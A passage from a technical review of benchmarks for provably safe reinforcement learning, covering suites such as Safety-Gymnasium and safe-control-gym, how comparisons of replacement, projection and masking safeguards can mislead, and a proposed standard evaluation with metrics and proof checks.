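*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends OpenAI's Safety Gym with more robots, tasks and camera-based environments. The robots range from Point, which has two controls, to Ant, which has eight motors in its four legs. Their tasks include reaching goals, pushing boxes, pressing buttons, circling and running. Constraints include obeying speed limits and avoiding hazardous areas, pillars, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. In a separate group of tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball while some finger joints must stay within a reduced range.

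The suite expresses constraints as costs. In the circling task, for example, the reward is highest for moving fast along a circle, and the cost is 1 at every step where the robot's position satisfies |x| > x_lim. The team evaluated 16 algorithms across 54 environments. Its main tables report each algorithm's reward divided by that of ordinary PPO, and its cost divided by a limit of 25 per episode.

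The suite runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and doesn't provide the equations of motion to a verifier. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, MuJoCo has no built-in interface for symbolic constraints, no structured way to add disturbances and no reference safe controllers. Researchers could write a model for Point themselves, because it moves in a plane with two controls. Ant is much harder to model because its feet repeatedly hit and leave the ground, which makes its possible next states hard to bound tightly.

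Verification would also require the gremlins' maximum speed and the robot's true position, but Point's built-in sensors measure acceleration, velocity, rotation and the magnetic field, not position. Starting conditions are partly random, and the running task starts the robot with some speed, so someone would have to check that it can still stop in time. The safety filters that Oh and colleagues tested on this suite relied on a learned fallback policy, so they had no hard guarantee.

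### Cost budgets and hard constraints

Even with a perfect model, Safety-Gymnasium's scores would not measure hard safety. Its formal problem limits the expected discounted cost:

E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ b.

Here c is the cost of a step and b is the budget. With costs of 0 and 1, a hard constraint instead requires

c(s_t, a_t) = 0 at every step t, for every disturbance the model allows.

The budget allows unsafe steps as long as their average is low enough. If nine episodes have no unsafe steps and a tenth has 250, the average is 25, which meets the suite's limit. Discounting weakens the formal constraint further. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 300 counts about 0.05 times as much as one at t = 0.

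The reported costs can't have been discounted this way, because the discounted total cannot exceed 100 and PPO's cost on the Ant speed task is 944. For this task, the reported cost is the number of steps in which the robot broke the speed limit, averaged over episodes. The table compares PPO with four algorithms designed to keep cost within a limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Steps over the speed limit |
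| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 5,900 | 943.6 |
| CUP | 3,297 | 23.6 |
| FOCOPS | 3,291 | 15.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 3,222 | 5.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 3,157 | 3.6 |

Ji and colleagues rank the agent with the highest reward within the violation budget as best, so CUP wins here despite breaking the speed limit about 24 times per episode. An agent with a verified safeguard that earned a reward of 3,100 and never broke the speed limit would rank below all four constrained algorithms. Staying further below the budget doesn't improve an agent's rank, so the ranking favours agents that use the budget to earn more reward.

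Setting b to zero would bring the two formulations much closer. Since costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means violations have probability zero. However, this applies only to the conditions the simulator generates, whereas a hard guarantee covers every disturbance within the stated bound. A measured cost of zero is weaker still, because ten episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a violation in up to 26 percent of episodes. These episodes also don't measure violations during training.

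*SMC-ES* (2026) tests trained policies more strictly, using statistical model checking with error and confidence parameters of 1 percent. This method relies on sampled runs, so its conclusions are still probabilistic. The paper includes well-known safe reinforcement learning algorithms for comparison but notes that they are not designed to achieve zero violations.

Cost budgets are useful for quantities that add up, such as energy use or wear, but they are a poor substitute for a rule the agent must never break, such as keeping a robot arm away from a person.

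### safe-control-gym

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark suite that gives learning agents and conventional controllers the same information. It covers the cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. The system must either stabilise at a point or follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight.

At the start of every episode, the suite provides the equations of motion in symbolic form. Software can differentiate these equations to construct a barrier function condition or use them to predict a plan's result. Constraints have the form c(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the control input, and must hold at every step. They can be simple bounds, linear or quadratic. This per-step requirement is much closer to a hard constraint than Safety-Gymnasium's budget, although the suite only reports violations and the controller must prevent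 them.

The researcher can also vary the system's mass, length and starting state, push it with external forces, or disturb its controls and measurements. Yuan and colleagues report tracking error, the amount of training data, robustness to disturbances and the fraction of time the system violates constraints. Researchers can use these metrics to compare learned and conventional controllers, but the metrics don't include how often a safeguard intervenes.

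Hard guarantees require care with the settings. One type of disturbance is white noise drawn from a normal distribution, which is unbounded. If a verifier used a bound of four standard deviations, the noise would exceed it in about six of every 100,000 steps. Researchers can choose a step or impulse of known size instead. They also have to restrict random starting states to a verified set.

The model may not cover the simulator's behaviour. The cart-pole equations leave out friction, while the simulation runs in PyBullet, a separate physics engine. A verifier therefore needs a bound on the difference between the model and the simulator. Some of the suite's example experiments deliberately give the controller wrong parameters to see whether it can learn to compensate. This is a useful test of learning, but a hard guarantee would have to hold from the first step despite this error.

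Yuan and colleagues ask a quadrotor to follow a path that extends beyond the permitted region. This task is particularly relevant to comparing safeguards because a safe agent has to deviate from the path, so safety conflicts with tracking accuracy. The stabilisation tasks that provide much of the existing evidence rarely create this conflict.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* describes safe-control-gym as the most suitable environment for the methods it covers, because it combines constraints, disturbances, nonlinear models and low-level control. Safe-control-gym also seems the most suitable for projection and other methods that need equations. However, its systems are small, with at most six state dimensions, and have only continuous controls.

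### MiniGridSafe

For discrete actions, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduces MiniGridSafe, which extends the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that may repeat unintentionally and other moving characters. Its main advantage is that it automatically translates each environment into a formal model in PRISM, a language for probabilistic model checking. The model therefore matches the environment by construction, and users don't have to write a separate model or a program that translates observations into its states.

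In the exported model, any other characters in the environment act against the agent. This supports a worst-case guarantee but can be conservative. In one example, an adversary patrols a fixed route, but verification also has to cover moves that the adversary would never make.

The paper presents two tasks, with five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent must cross slippery ground beside lava and has a 10 percent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. One shield accepts actions with a risk of at most 0.01, and the other accepts actions with a risk of at most 0.001. Agents with either shield soon earned high rewards but still had a few violations. The shields are probabilistic, and their limits apply to each action rather than to the whole episode.

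In the second task, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by the adversary, and the permitted risk is zero. The shielded agent learned quickly and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent was caught repeatedly. A hard guarantee is possible in this task because the shield is designed for the worst possible adversary.

If no action meets the risk limit, the shield allows the least risky ones instead of stopping the episode. An agent that starts in such a state therefore has no hard guarantee, even with a limit of zero. Researchers should check the starting state before training. The software also has to store every state explicitly, so it works only for small state spaces.

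MiniGridSafe supports masking and replacement, but projection is unsuitable for its discrete moves. Its learning experiments use only masking. The paper reports reward and safety violations throughout training.

### Suites for specific applications

CommonRoad is a format for driving tasks. According to *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), the format specifies the road network, obstacles, vehicle models, goals, constraints and cost functions, and gives each benchmark a compact identifier so that others can reconstruct it. CommonRoad-RL, by Wang, Krasowski and Althoff, is a configurable learning environment built on this format. *CommonUppRoad* (2024) combines formal modelling, verification and learning for autonomous vehicles.

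These tools give a verifier a vehicle model and a precise scenario, but other traffic is still hard to handle. A recorded car follows the same path whatever the agent does, so it could hit an agent that brakes to stay safe. To prove legal safety, researchers have to limit what other drivers may do, define fault and check that each scenario starts in a verified state.

Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2023) present *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of tasks in which a robot works with a person. They describe it as the first benchmark suite to include a shield that provably guarantees human safety. In six tasks, they found that agents trained with an imitation reward could outperform the expert they imitated, and that agents hardly overfitted to the training data.

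With the built-in shield, researchers don't have to construct a verifier, and violations are impossible as long as the shield's assumptions hold. Researchers can compare learning algorithms under the same shield, but comparing replacement, projection and masking is harder because it requires access to the underlying safety check. If the original shield stayed active behind a new safeguard, it could correct that safeguard's mistakes, which would then not appear in the results.

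In power systems, *CommonPower* (2024) represents an electricity grid symbolically and automatically derives both robust predictive controllers and safeguards for learning agents. This removes much of the manual work and ensures that learned and conventional controllers use the same system description. The toolbox supports one or several agents. Its guarantee would still depend on bounds for uncertain quantities such as demand and solar power. *CommonPower* lists further types of safeguard as future work.

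*BarrierBench* (2025) comes from research on verification rather than learning. It contains 100 dynamical systems with one to eight dimensions, 68 of which have a controller to design. Each system has a starting set and an unsafe set, and the task is to find a barrier certificate proving that the system never reaches the unsafe set from the starting set. Provably safe reinforcement learning needs this kind of constraint, but the systems would need rewards, episode rules and, where absent, disturbance bounds before an agent could train on them.

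### Which methods each suite can host

In the table, "yes" means the suite's model, constraints and actions already suit the category, so a researcher only has to add or select a verifier and safeguard. The last column lists what a hard guarantee still requires.

| Suite | Actions | Replacement | Projection | Masking | Still needed for a hard guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Continuous | Only without a hard guarantee | Only without a hard guarantee | No | Model, disturbance bounds, verified starts, zero-violation rule |
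| safe-control-gym | Continuous | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the verifier can compute the action set | Bound on model error, bounded disturbances, verified starts |
| MiniGridSafe | Discrete | Yes | No | Yes | Risk limit of zero, verified start |
| CommonRoad-RL | Discrete or continuous | Yes | With continuous actions | With discrete actions | Limits on other drivers' behaviour, definition of fault, verified starts |
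| human-robot-gym | Continuous | Built-in shield | Needs access to the safety check | Needs access to the safety check | Assumptions of the built-in shield |
| CommonPower | Mainly continuous | With a verified backup | Yes, from symbolic constraints | Needs the verified action set | Bounds on demand and generation, verified starts |
| BarrierBench | Varies by system | No, not a learning suite | No, not a learning suite | No, not a learning suite | Rewards, episode rules, any missing disturbance bounds |

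## Why comparisons can mislead

Two safeguards tested on the same task with the same learning algorithm can differ in more than their category. One may have a better verifier, a more capable backup controller or a finer list of actions. These can change the reward as much as the choice between replacement, projection and masking. The car's pedal, with its action space [−1, 1] and verified set [−1, 0.2], is simple enough that we can quantify several of these differences.

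### Unequal safety functions

Suppose the reward for pedal position a is −(a − 0.4)², which is highest at 0.4. A projection agent whose verifier accepts [−1, 0.2] can earn at most −0.04, by executing 0.2. A replacement agent with a less conservative verifier that accepts [−1, 0.5] can execute 0.4 and earn 0. This difference in reward comes entirely from the verifiers, because if the agents swapped them, projection could earn 0 and replacement at most −0.04. A reader who saw only the categories and the rewards would wrongly conclude that replacement is better.

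Oh and colleagues found a similar result within a single category in their Safety-Gymnasium experiments. Both filters used replacement, but on the Circle task the agent with the simulation-based filter earned significantly more reward than the one with the network-based filter. The network-based filter let some violations through, so conservatism may not be the only cause of its agent's lower reward.

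A stricter verifier can also make a method look better. Suppose the best pedal position is −0.6 and the reward is −(a + 0.6)². Both verifiers allow the best action, but the stricter one rules out more bad actions, so an untrained agent under random replacement receives an average reward of −0.16 with the stricter verifier and −0.31 with the looser one. In a short experiment, the method would therefore score higher with the stricter verifier. Krasowski and colleagues likewise suggest that safeguarded agents may learn faster because they have fewer actions to explore.

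### Unequal prior knowledge

A backup controller can sometimes do the task itself, because it is built with an engineer's knowledge of the system. In the 2022 version of their benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues used a linear-quadratic regulator as the failsafe controller for the pendulum. Such regulators are a standard way to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, which is also what the agent had to learn to do.

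The published quadrotor results show how hard it is to separate the agent's skill from the failsafe controller's. The best continuous PPO agent had a return of −0.27, but the controller acted in 27 percent of its steps after training. With an adaption penalty, the controller acted in only 8 percent of the steps and the return was −0.31. This difference in return is small compared with the variation between episodes, so it is only weak evidence that the agent flew worse on its own. For discrete PPO, the return instead rose with the penalty, from −0.34 to −0.19, while the controller's share of steps fell from 41 percent to 1 percent.

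Agents without a safeguard usually get no model of the system, so when a safeguarded agent beats them, its model may explain part of the advantage. Some prior knowledge also comes from training that the results leave out, such as the 2 million steps needed to train Oh and colleagues' fallback policy.

### Set shapes that suit one category

A task's designer can decide the result of a comparison by choosing where the best action lies. If the best pedal position is −0.6, a projection agent can propose it, and the safeguard executes it unchanged for a reward of 0. An agent under the centred mask [−0.2, 0.2] can get no closer than −0.2, for a reward of −0.16. If the best position were 0.1, both agents could receive 0.

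A centred mask probably suits stabilisation tasks better than most other tasks, because the system spends much of its time near the target, where small corrections around the middle of the action range are often enough. Even so, Krasowski and colleagues found that their mask did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor.

The ray and generator masks of Stolz and colleagues can reach −0.6 in this example, but they need a convex verified set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that with continuous actions, the set of safe actions is often very complex and non-convex. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on either side, so that its verified steering actions are [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], and the reward is −(a − 0.7)². A projection method that can search both intervals can execute 0.7 and earn 0. A convex mask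 covers only one interval. If the software picks the left one, the agent's best action is −0.5, which earns −1.44.

### Different computing time per step

Researchers usually plot reward against the number of training steps. Suppose one agent needs 50,000 steps of 2 milliseconds each to learn a task, and another needs 20,000 steps of 20 milliseconds each. The second agent needs 60 percent fewer steps but takes 400 seconds instead of 100. The first agent is the better choice in a simulator, but the second is better on a physical robot, where each step takes a fixed time and wears out parts.

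Small tasks can hide how much computation a method adds. According to Stolz and colleagues, the added computation grows with the square of the number of action dimensions for the generator mask and with the cube for the distributional mask. Going from two dimensions to six therefore multiplies the first by 9 and the second by 27. Slow methods may also be missing from the hardest tasks, as the distributional mask was from the walker. Averaging each method's rank over only the tasks it completed would then leave the hardest task out of the slowest method's average.

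A simulator also waits for the safeguard to finish, but a moving robot can't. If the robot needs a command every 50 milliseconds and projection sometimes takes 80, it needs another source of safe actions in the meantime. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise pairing projection and masking with a failsafe controller. The robot then uses failsafe replacement whenever projection misses a deadline, so simulated results for projection alone no longer describe the robot's behavior.

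### Different specifications

Two agents can both have perfect safety records but earn different rewards because they follow different safety rules. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, starts 60 metres from a wall and earns reward for the distance it covers in an episode of 2.9 seconds. One verifier proves safety only until the end of the episode, so the car can keep its speed and cover 58 metres. The episode ends with the car 2 metres from the wall and a crash unavoidable. Another verifier proves safety for all time. If the car can reliably brake at 5 m/s², this verifier makes it start braking after one second, so it covers only 49 metres. Neither car violates its specification during the episode, but the first earns 18 percent more reward.

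Krasowski and colleagues write that methods are hard to compare partly because the definition of safety depends on the application. They add that more complex guarantees, such as rules in temporal logic, usually take more computation. A method that enforces traffic rules may therefore look slower and less successful than one that only avoids collisions.

### Coarse discretisation

Wang's masking agent had only three actions, and having so few can lower the reward, as in the pedal example. Suppose the agent can choose only −1, 0 or 1, and the best position is again −0.6. The mask correctly removes 1. The best remaining choice is −1, which gives a reward of −0.16, whereas a continuous projection agent can get 0. With 21 evenly spaced positions, the masking agent could choose −0.6 and also get 0. Krasowski and colleagues used 21 torques for the pendulum, and in the 2022 version they found no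 significant difference in final reward between discrete and continuous actions.

On the quadrotor, the discrete agents did better than the continuous ones. Without a safeguard, discrete PPO had a return of −0.11 after training and no violations, while continuous PPO had a return of −0.86 and a violation rate of 0.94. This difference could easily distort a comparison between categories. Among the continuous PPO agents, projection had a higher return (−0.31) than masking (−0.43), but masking would seem better if continuous PPO with projection were compared with discrete PPO with masking, which had a return of −0.25.

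### Uneven tuning of penalties

An adaption penalty can reverse a ranking. These are the quadrotor returns for continuous PPO:

| Safeguard | Without penalty | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.28 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.33 |

Projection does better than replacement without the penalty but worse with it. This result may underrate projection, because Krasowski and colleagues used only a constant penalty, and proportional penalties often worked better in the studies that Markgraf and colleagues cite.

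Comparing each method's best configuration also favors methods with more configurations. The benchmark has six for replacement, four for projection and one for masking, since a masked agent never proposes an action that a penalty could discourage. Suppose six configurations are equally good and each measured mean has a standard error of 0.03. The best of the six will look about 0.04 better than it is, on average. With TD3, masking beat random replacement by only 0.03, so a 0.04 advantage is enough to change the order.

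A comparison can be unfair even when all methods use identical settings. Markgraf and colleagues used settings tuned without a safeguard, which may suit one safeguard better than another. Stolz and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the result depends on how well the search for each method's settings went.

### Averages that hide reversals

Krasowski and colleagues report that replacement did better than projection and masking on average across five algorithms. The table shows quadrotor returns for four of them after training, without penalties. To use projection with discrete actions, the designer has to round the projected action to one of those actions and make sure the rounded action is still safe.

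| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| Average | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Projection and masking have the same average but differ by 0.06 to 0.12 with each algorithm. Projection is better with continuous PPO and DQN, and masking is better with discrete PPO and TD3. Replacement has the best average but is best with only two of the four algorithms. Some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between episodes, so the ranking within a row is uncertain too. Still, an engineer who has already chosen TD3 learns more from the TD3 row than from the average.

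Averaging also makes the agents without a safeguard look worse than some of them were. Three of the five lost control of the quadrotor, which pulled down the group's average. Discrete PPO without a safeguard did at least as well as each of its eleven safeguarded versions, although nothing guaranteed its safety.

### What the intervention rate measures

Krasowski and colleagues also compare how much each safeguard intervenes. For replacement and projection, they use the share of steps in which the safeguard altered the action. Their mask rescales almost every proposal, so for masking they give a different quantity:

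V(episode) / V(equilibrium).

The "intervention rate" is the average volume of the verified action set over an episode, divided by its volume at the system's equilibrium. As printed, this ratio rises when the agent has more freedom, whereas an intervention rate should fall. For example, suppose a pendulum's verified action interval has length 1.6 when the pendulum is upright. If the interval's average length over an episode is 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. If a looser mask raises the average to 1.2, the ratio rises to 0.75.

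The published numbers suggest that the program calculated something else. Several masked agents balanced the pendulum almost perfectly and have a rate of 0.00, although a system that stays near its equilibrium should have a ratio near 1. Subtracting the ratio from 1 would explain the numbers. The 2022 version used a formula of that kind, 1 − |A_φ(s)| / |A|, which compares the verified set with the whole action space.

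Reversing the ratio would correct its direction, but the rate would still measure different things for different categories. With the verified set [−1, 0.2], the 2022 formula gives a masked agent a rate of 0.4 in that state, whichever action it chooses. A replacement agent has a rate of 0 if it always proposes 0.1 and a rate of 1 if it always proposes 0.8. For masking, the rate therefore measures how much of the action range is masked in the states the agent visits, while for replacement it measures how often the agent proposes an unsafe action.

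The volume also depends on the number of action dimensions. If the mask halves the permitted range in every dimension, the 2022 formula gives 0.5 for one dimension, 0.75 for two and 0.98 for six. Using the equilibrium as the reference can also hide how much the mask restricts the agent. If the verifier accepts only a tenth of the action space at the equilibrium, an agent that stays there has a corrected rate of 0, even though the mask always excludes 90 percent of its actions.

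The rate is more meaningful for comparing replacement with projection, but it ignores the size of each correction. With SAC on the quadrotor, projection altered 52 percent of the actions and random replacement altered 5 percent. Some of this gap probably comes from projection's drift towards the boundary, which is a real weakness. But if projection moved each altered action by 0.02 and replacement moved it by 0.6, the average correction per step would be about 0.01 for projection and 0.03 for replacement, which would reverse the order.

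The finding that replacement intervenes less often than projection therefore holds, but the comparison with masking means little. Krasowski and colleagues also observe that lower intervention rates often coincide with higher rewards. An agent that has learned to hover well needs few corrections and earns higher rewards anyway, so this pattern doesn't show that interventions lower the reward.

### Why zero violations cannot rank safe methods

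The number of violations can distinguish a provably safe agent from an unsafe one, but it can't rank provably safe agents, because the induction proof guarantees zero violations for all of them. If a violation occurs, either the program contains an error or the real system has left the range that the model covers, and neither shows that one category has a stronger guarantee than another.

Methods from different categories can differ in safety when the verifier's model is wrong. In the earlier example, a car travels at 20 m/s, 41 metres from a wall, and the verifier assumes braking of 5 m/s². The failsafe controller brakes fully at once, while projection first brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. If the brakes can manage only 4.9 m/s², the car with the failsafe controller stops 18 centimetres from the wall, and the car with projection hits it at about 2.8 m/s. Both cars stop in time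 under the original assumption, so this comparison is a useful test of robustness, but it measures what happens outside the guarantee.

### Whether to share one safety function

A shared safety function would remove several of these problems. Krasowski and colleagues used one for each task and argued that an explicit safe set made the comparison fair. If all the agents can reach the whole verified set, any lasting difference in reward must come from learning. Sharing can also save work because, as Oh and colleagues note, engineers need to compute a safety filter only once for any number of task policies, as long as the dynamics and failure states stay the same.

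Comparing methods with a shared function requires every method to be able to use that function efficiently, which Krasowski and colleagues list as a limitation. The function therefore has to supply as much of the verified set as masking needs, which becomes computationally demanding as systems grow. In 2022, the team expected that it might be hard to find a more complex task on which all the methods could be implemented comparably. As a result, these comparisons tend to use small, well-behaved systems, and their results may not hold for other systems.

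Sharing a verifier can also take away a method's main strength. Suppose a verifier that has to describe the whole safe set can prove only [−1, 0.2] safe, while one that examines a single proposal in detail can prove any position up to 0.5 safe. Failsafe replacement can use the second verifier, but a continuous mask can't. If the reward is again −(a − 0.4)², sharing the first verifier lowers the replacement agent's reward by 0.04. The same difference was an unfair advantage in the first example, where projection could have used the less conservative verifier too, but here it is a real benefit of replacement, which can use such a verifier because it needs so little information.

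A benchmark can also put projection at a disadvantage. The safeguard in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* handles nonlinear systems with disturbances and moving obstacles. If a benchmark replaced its verifier with a fixed convex set that a mask could also use, the test would leave out the situations the safeguard was built to handle.

Letting each method keep its own verifier avoids this and shows how complete systems perform, including how conservative they are and how much computing time they need. But readers can't tell which part of a system produced the result. A method may win because its designers spent more time on the verifier, and the ranking may change if someone improves a competing method's verifier.

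Whether methods should share a verifier or each use their own depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher testing whether agents learn better from the closest verified action than from a random one needs a shared verifier. An engineer choosing a safeguard for a particular drone needs to see each method with its best available verifier. If replacement wins with its own verifier but only ties with a shared one, the engineer should still choose replacement, but the researcher should look for the cause of its advantage in the verifier.

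## What a standard evaluation would need

After running their own benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues asked for common test tasks and for comparisons of replacement, projection and masking on more complex systems, under safety rules beyond stabilisation and obstacle avoidance. They also asked for more automatic tools, because testing a safeguard currently requires expert knowledge of verification. Suites such as safe-control-gym and MiniGridSafe meet only some of these requests. A standard could build on these suites with additions that address the weaknesses of past comparisons.

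### The task package

The last column of the table separates the parts that have a published precedent from those that are inferences.

| Component | Requirement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | Equations that software can read, and a bound on their difference from the simulator | Equations from Yuan and colleagues; bound inferred |
| Disturbances | A bounded set W, and the same disturbance sequence for every method | Bounded set from Krasowski and colleagues; repeatable sequences from Yuan and colleagues |
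| Specification | Rules for every step, including some about order or timing | Request by Krasowski and colleagues |
| Starting states | Only states that every reference safety function verifies | Inferred |
| Failsafe controller | One verified controller that every method may use | Krasowski and colleagues |
| Safety functions | Three levels of conservatism | Inferred |
| Actions | Matched discrete and continuous versions | Inferred |

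Rules about timing need no new kind of safety function if the state includes the necessary times, as in the water tank example.

A safety function remains correct if its model assumes worse conditions than can occur, so designers can make it more conservative in steps. Suppose a simulated car can always brake at 8 m/s² or more. Safety functions that assume 8, 6.25 and 5 m/s² are all correct, but at 20 m/s they require stopping distances of 25, 32 and 40 metres. A ranking of safeguards that holds at all three levels does not depend on how conservative one safety function is.

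The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* makes it easier to vary a shield, because researchers can use its stored risk values to build masking and replacement shields with any risk threshold. A hard guarantee, however, requires a threshold of zero, so different levels of strictness have to come from the model's assumptions.

More conservative verifiers also verify fewer states. At 20 m/s and 35 metres from the wall, the car has a verified action under the first two verifiers but not under the third. Episodes should therefore start only in states that the most conservative verifier verifies, so that the task is the same at all three levels.

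The discrete version can use a fixed list of actions from the continuous version, but in some states the list may contain no verified action. For example, if the verified set is [0.02, 0.08] and the listed pedal positions are multiples of 0.1, the continuous agent has a verified action and the discrete agent has none. Designers can prevent this by computing a control invariant set for the listed actions and using it in both versions. The set is also control invariant for the continuous version, because the continuous range includes every listed action.

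The suite should also include both tasks where the best action is safe and tasks where some of the actions with the highest reward are unsafe, because each kind can reveal problems that the other misses. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared safeguarded and unsafe training on both. When the best action was safe, agents with unmodified safeguards did worse than agents without one, although projection matched unsafe training when an extra training term was added. In an energy task where some of the actions with the highest reward were unsafe, wrong gradients could stall learning.

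### Two tracks

In a shared-function track, every safeguard would use the same safety function at each level of conservatism, as in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. The package would supply the function in each form a safeguard might need: a yes-or-no check for one action, a list of inequalities, and a set that a mask can use. All three forms must describe the same verified actions, because a simplified set for masking would bring back the unequal conservatism that the track is meant to remove. This track would show whether agents learn better with replacement, projection or masking.

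In an open track, each team would receive only the dynamics, the disturbance set and the specification, and would supply its own verifier. The results would help an engineer choose a complete system but would not show how the categories compare.

Teams in both tracks would have to declare two choices that affect learning. The first is whether the safeguard is part of the environment or part of the policy, which Markgraf and colleagues showed makes a difference. The second is which action the agent records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action and not only on the unsafe proposal, but recording the executed action harmed PPO in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. The simplest solution is to count each combination of these choices as a separate configuration.

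Each task also needs baselines. The usual one is an agent without a safeguard, and safe-control-gym adds conventional controllers such as the linear-quadratic regulator. Testing the failsafe controller alone and an untrained agent with each safeguard would also show how much of the reward comes from the safeguard itself. If a trained agent earns barely more reward than an untrained one with the same safeguard, it has learned little.

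### Measures

A single score can't cover everything an engineer needs to know. The following measures are inferences from problems in earlier comparisons. J is the average undiscounted return, a is the proposed action, ã is the executed action, and T is the number of steps.

| Measure | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Relative return | (J − J_failsafe) / (J* − J_failsafe) |
| Size of correction | (1/T) Σ ‖(ã − a) / (a_max − a_min)‖ |
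| Safe actions rejected | 1 − Σ vol(A_φ(s)) / Σ vol(A_safe(s)), over a fixed list of states |
| Time per step | Median, 99th percentile and maximum, plus the share of steps over the deadline |
| Offline computation | Processor hours and environment steps used before training |
| Dependence on the safeguard | J with the safeguard − J without it, plus the violation rate without it |

**Relative return** compares the agent's return with that of the best safe policy, J*, and that of the failsafe controller acting alone. Returns should be undiscounted because algorithms use different discount factors. On the quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues used 0.98 for TD3 and 0.99999 for DQN, so a reward 100 steps away had 13% of the weight of an immediate reward under TD3 and almost full weight under DQN. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends treating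 such discounting as part of the agent and leaving it out of the score.

If organisers also compute the best return with verified actions, J*_φ, they can split an agent's loss into two parts:

J* − J = (J* − J*_φ) + (J*_φ − J).

An agent can fall short of the best safe reward because the verifier rejects some safe actions and because learning is imperfect. Suppose the reward for pedal position a is −(a − 0.4)², positions up to 0.3 are safe, and the verifier accepts positions up to 0.2. The best safe reward is −0.01, and the best verified reward is −0.04. An agent that executes 0.1 earns −0.09. Of its 0.08 shortfall, 0.03 comes from the verifier's conservatism and 0.05 from imperfect learning.

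Dynamic programming on a fine grid can approximate J* for a pendulum with two state dimensions, but it can hardly do so for a quadrotor with six. For larger tasks, organisers could instead use the best return any verified system has achieved, label it as such and update it. If the failsafe controller already comes close to J*, the task is a poor test of learning, and the ratio means little because its denominator is nearly zero.

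**The size of correction** is the change to the action, with each dimension divided by its range so that the choice of units does not affect the result. If a pedal ranges from -1 (full braking) to 1, moving it from 0.8 to 0.2 counts as 0.3, and moving it from 0.8 to full braking counts as 0.9. Organisers should report the failsafe controller's share of steps separately, because a proactive safeguard may make many small corrections to avoid a few abrupt ones. As with the intervention rate, masking needs a different comparison, which the next measure provides.

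**The share of safe actions rejected** applies to all three categories. With the verified set [−1, 0.2] and the safe set [−1, 0.3], it is 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 8 percent. For a mask, the verified set should contain only the actions the agent can reach, so the share rises to 69 percent under the centred mask [−0.2, 0.2]. The evaluation should use a fixed list of states, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by staying where few actions are unsafe.

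In larger systems, nobody can compute the full set of safe actions. Correct verifiers never accept an unsafe action, so any action that at least one of them accepts is safe. Organisers can therefore use the union of all teams' verified sets in place of A_safe(s). The measured share of safe actions that a verifier rejects is then a lower bound on the true share.

**Time per step** has to include verification, correction and any call to the failsafe controller, and all methods have to run on the same hardware. A safeguard that meets its deadline in 99.9 percent of steps still misses an average of one deadline per 1,000-step episode. The longest measured time is not a proven upper limit.

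**Offline computation** should include the training of any learned fallback policy.

**Dependence on the safeguard** shows whether the agent has learned safe behaviour, and researchers can measure it only in simulation. For replacement, projection and discrete masking, they can measure it by removing the safeguard. Removing a ray or generator mask, however, changes what the agent's output means. With the mask, for example, a proposal of 0.8 may have produced a pedal position of only 0.11. A drop in return would then reflect this change in meaning, so the measure does not suit these masks.

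### Checking the guarantee

A standard evaluation should check the safety proof as well as the experimental runs, because zero violations in those runs is weak evidence for a hard guarantee.

For a control invariant set S_inv, a team could submit the set and a controller κ that is supposed to keep the system inside it. An independent program would then check two conditions:

- S_inv ⊆ S_safe;
- g(s, κ(s), w) ∈ S_inv for every state s in S_inv and every disturbance w in W, where g gives the next state.

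Checking a set is usually easier than finding it. If the system and the controller are linear and both sets are polytopes, the program only has to test combinations of their corners. It should also allow for rounding errors. Because the code could use a correct set wrongly, the program then has to confirm that the safeguard executes only actions that lead back into S_inv.

A search for violations can find errors in the code that a check of the mathematics would miss. The guarantee covers every policy and every allowed disturbance, so the search program can choose both the proposed actions and the disturbances, and it should choose those most likely to cause a violation. The drone above the triangular yard shows why random testing is not enough. Suppose a faulty verifier accepts the action (1, −0.5). If β₁ and β₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the wind pushes the drone out of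 the yard in only 1.6 percent of attempts, so 50 random attempts have a 46 percent chance of missing the error, while testing the four extreme gusts is certain to find it.

One confirmed violation within the model's assumptions would disprove a method's safety guarantee, and the method would not count as provably safe until its designers fixed the error. A search that finds no violations proves little, especially if the search program is weak. Organisers could test that program by giving it safeguards with deliberate errors and counting how many of the errors it finds.

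### Seeds and intervals

Krasowski and colleagues trained ten seeds per configuration. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, detecting a true difference Δ between two methods takes about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

seeds per method. The two constants correspond to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds by this kind of power analysis.

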